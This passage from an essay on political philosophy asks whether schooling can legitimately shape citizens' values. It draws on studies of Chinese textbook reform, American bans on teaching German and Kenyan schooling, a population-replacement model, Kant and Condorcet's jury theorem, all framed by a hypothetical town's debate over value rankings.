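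The researchers first used government documents to identify the attitudes the reform was supposed to encourage, then checked whether the textbooks had changed accordingly. Students who used the new books had more positive views of how China is governed, different views of democracy and more doubts about free markets, often as the government had intended. The evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed.

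Some of these students may have given the answers they thought were safe. That alone wouldn't explain the result, because students who had used the old books lived under the same government. But the new books may have taught students which answers the government preferred, as well as persuading them. The mixed evidence on behaviour makes this harder to rule out.

Compulsion can also strengthen the group identity it is meant to weaken. After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to speed up the assimilation of German-speaking families. Vasiliki Fouka found in 2020 that affected children were later more likely to marry other German Americans and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer to fight in the Second World War.

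So governments can change what people value. But the Chinese and German studies measured whether people's attitudes had changed, not whether people had become better at judging for themselves. A government that produces the opinions it wants may have made its citizens less mature.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values converge without anyone imposing them as countries become richer and better educated. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) used surveys from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that, on the whole, values had moved further apart. Values diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, though neighbouring countries had become more alike.

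The gap between two countries' values can grow even when both are moving in the same direction. If support for some value rises from 30% to 70% in one country and from 20% to 35% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 35. The slower country may catch up later, but 40 years of economic growth and better communication have not yet made the world's values more alike overall.

### How long would it take?

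If adults rarely change their values, a society's values change mainly as young people replace old ones. Suppose 30% of a town's adults prefer SEL. Each year 1.5% of the adults die or move away, and the same number of young adults replace them, all of whom prefer SEL because the schools are so effective. The adults who die or move away all belong to the original population, so 30% of them prefer SEL too.

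The town gains 1.5 percentage points of support each year from newcomers and loses 0.45 from departures, a net gain of 1.05. At that rate, support takes about 29 years (30 ÷ 1.05) to rise from 30% to 60%. It would take longer if the schools were less effective.

| Newcomers who prefer SEL | Yearly gain | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 points | 19 | 29 |
| 80% | 0.75 points | 27 | 40 |
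| 60% | 0.45 points | 44 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.30 points | 67 | never |

If newcomers are as likely to leave as anyone else, even perfect schools would take about 37 years to reach 60%. Persuading some adults would shorten that time.

Once more than half the town prefers SEL, it becomes the majority ranking and there can be no cycle. With perfect schools this takes about 19 years, so the town reaches ordering coherence long before general agreement. But the council would have to keep to the same plan throughout, and the children who would make it succeed have no vote when it begins.

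### Teaching people to judge for themselves

Defenders of Lena and Sam's schools can point out that nobody chooses their first values. Parents, teachers, friends and laws shape every child, and if a town refused to teach values, others would teach them instead. Outside influences shaped Ella's love of equality too. If such influence meant that a value wasn't a person's own, nobody would have values of their own.

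This is a good reason to reject the idea that all shaping of values is imposition, but it doesn't show that all ways of shaping them are equally good. One school might teach the best arguments for liberty, security and equality, and grade pupils on how well they reason. Another might teach only the case for security and give top marks for agreeing. Even if 60% of the pupils at each school end up preferring SEL, only the first school has helped them to judge for themselves.

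Some questions help to tell such schools apart:

- Do pupils hear the best case for the views their teachers reject?
- Can they disagree without being punished?
- Would they keep their values if they knew how they had come to hold them?
- Would the school count itself successful if a thoughtful pupil ended up with ELS?

Lena and Sam's plan fails the last test, because they have already decided which ranking the pupils should reach. Kant also gives a reason to keep the curriculum open to revision. He argued that no generation may bind the next to an unchangeable creed, even by solemn contract, because this would prevent people from correcting their errors. A temporary arrangement might be acceptable if everyone remained free to criticise it in public.

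Schooling can make people less deferential even when nobody is trying to teach them a particular political opinion. In 2016, Willa Friedman and colleagues published a study of a scholarship programme for girls in randomly chosen Kenyan schools. The programme raised test scores and led more girls to attend secondary school. As young women, those from the programme schools knew more about politics and were less willing to accept domestic violence or political authority.

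This is some of the best evidence that outsiders can foster maturity, and it fits Elster's point that the most effective way may be to aim at something else. But the young women were no more likely to say they would vote. They also became more likely to see political violence as legitimate, so people who judge for themselves may reach conclusions that alarm their teachers.

If a school makes everyone prefer SEL, the town has both agreement and ordering coherence, since neither depends on where the values came from. But we learn very little from this about which values the residents would hold if they were mature. If the school could just as easily have made them all prefer ELS, their agreement is mainly evidence of what was in the textbook.

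Independent judgment matters particularly if, as Condorcet thought, votes are evidence of a truth. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they all copy a book that has a 60% chance of being right, the majority's chance is only 60%, however many people vote. A school that makes everyone in a town think alike therefore prevents the town from learning most of what it could have learned by asking them.

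Lena and Sam can still make Ella pay for a school and a library, give her real decisions to make, and keep arguing with her. Forcing her into a classroom is much harder to defend, because preferring equality to security harms nobody and they can outvote her anyway. If she has heard their arguments and still prefers equality, she may simply disagree.
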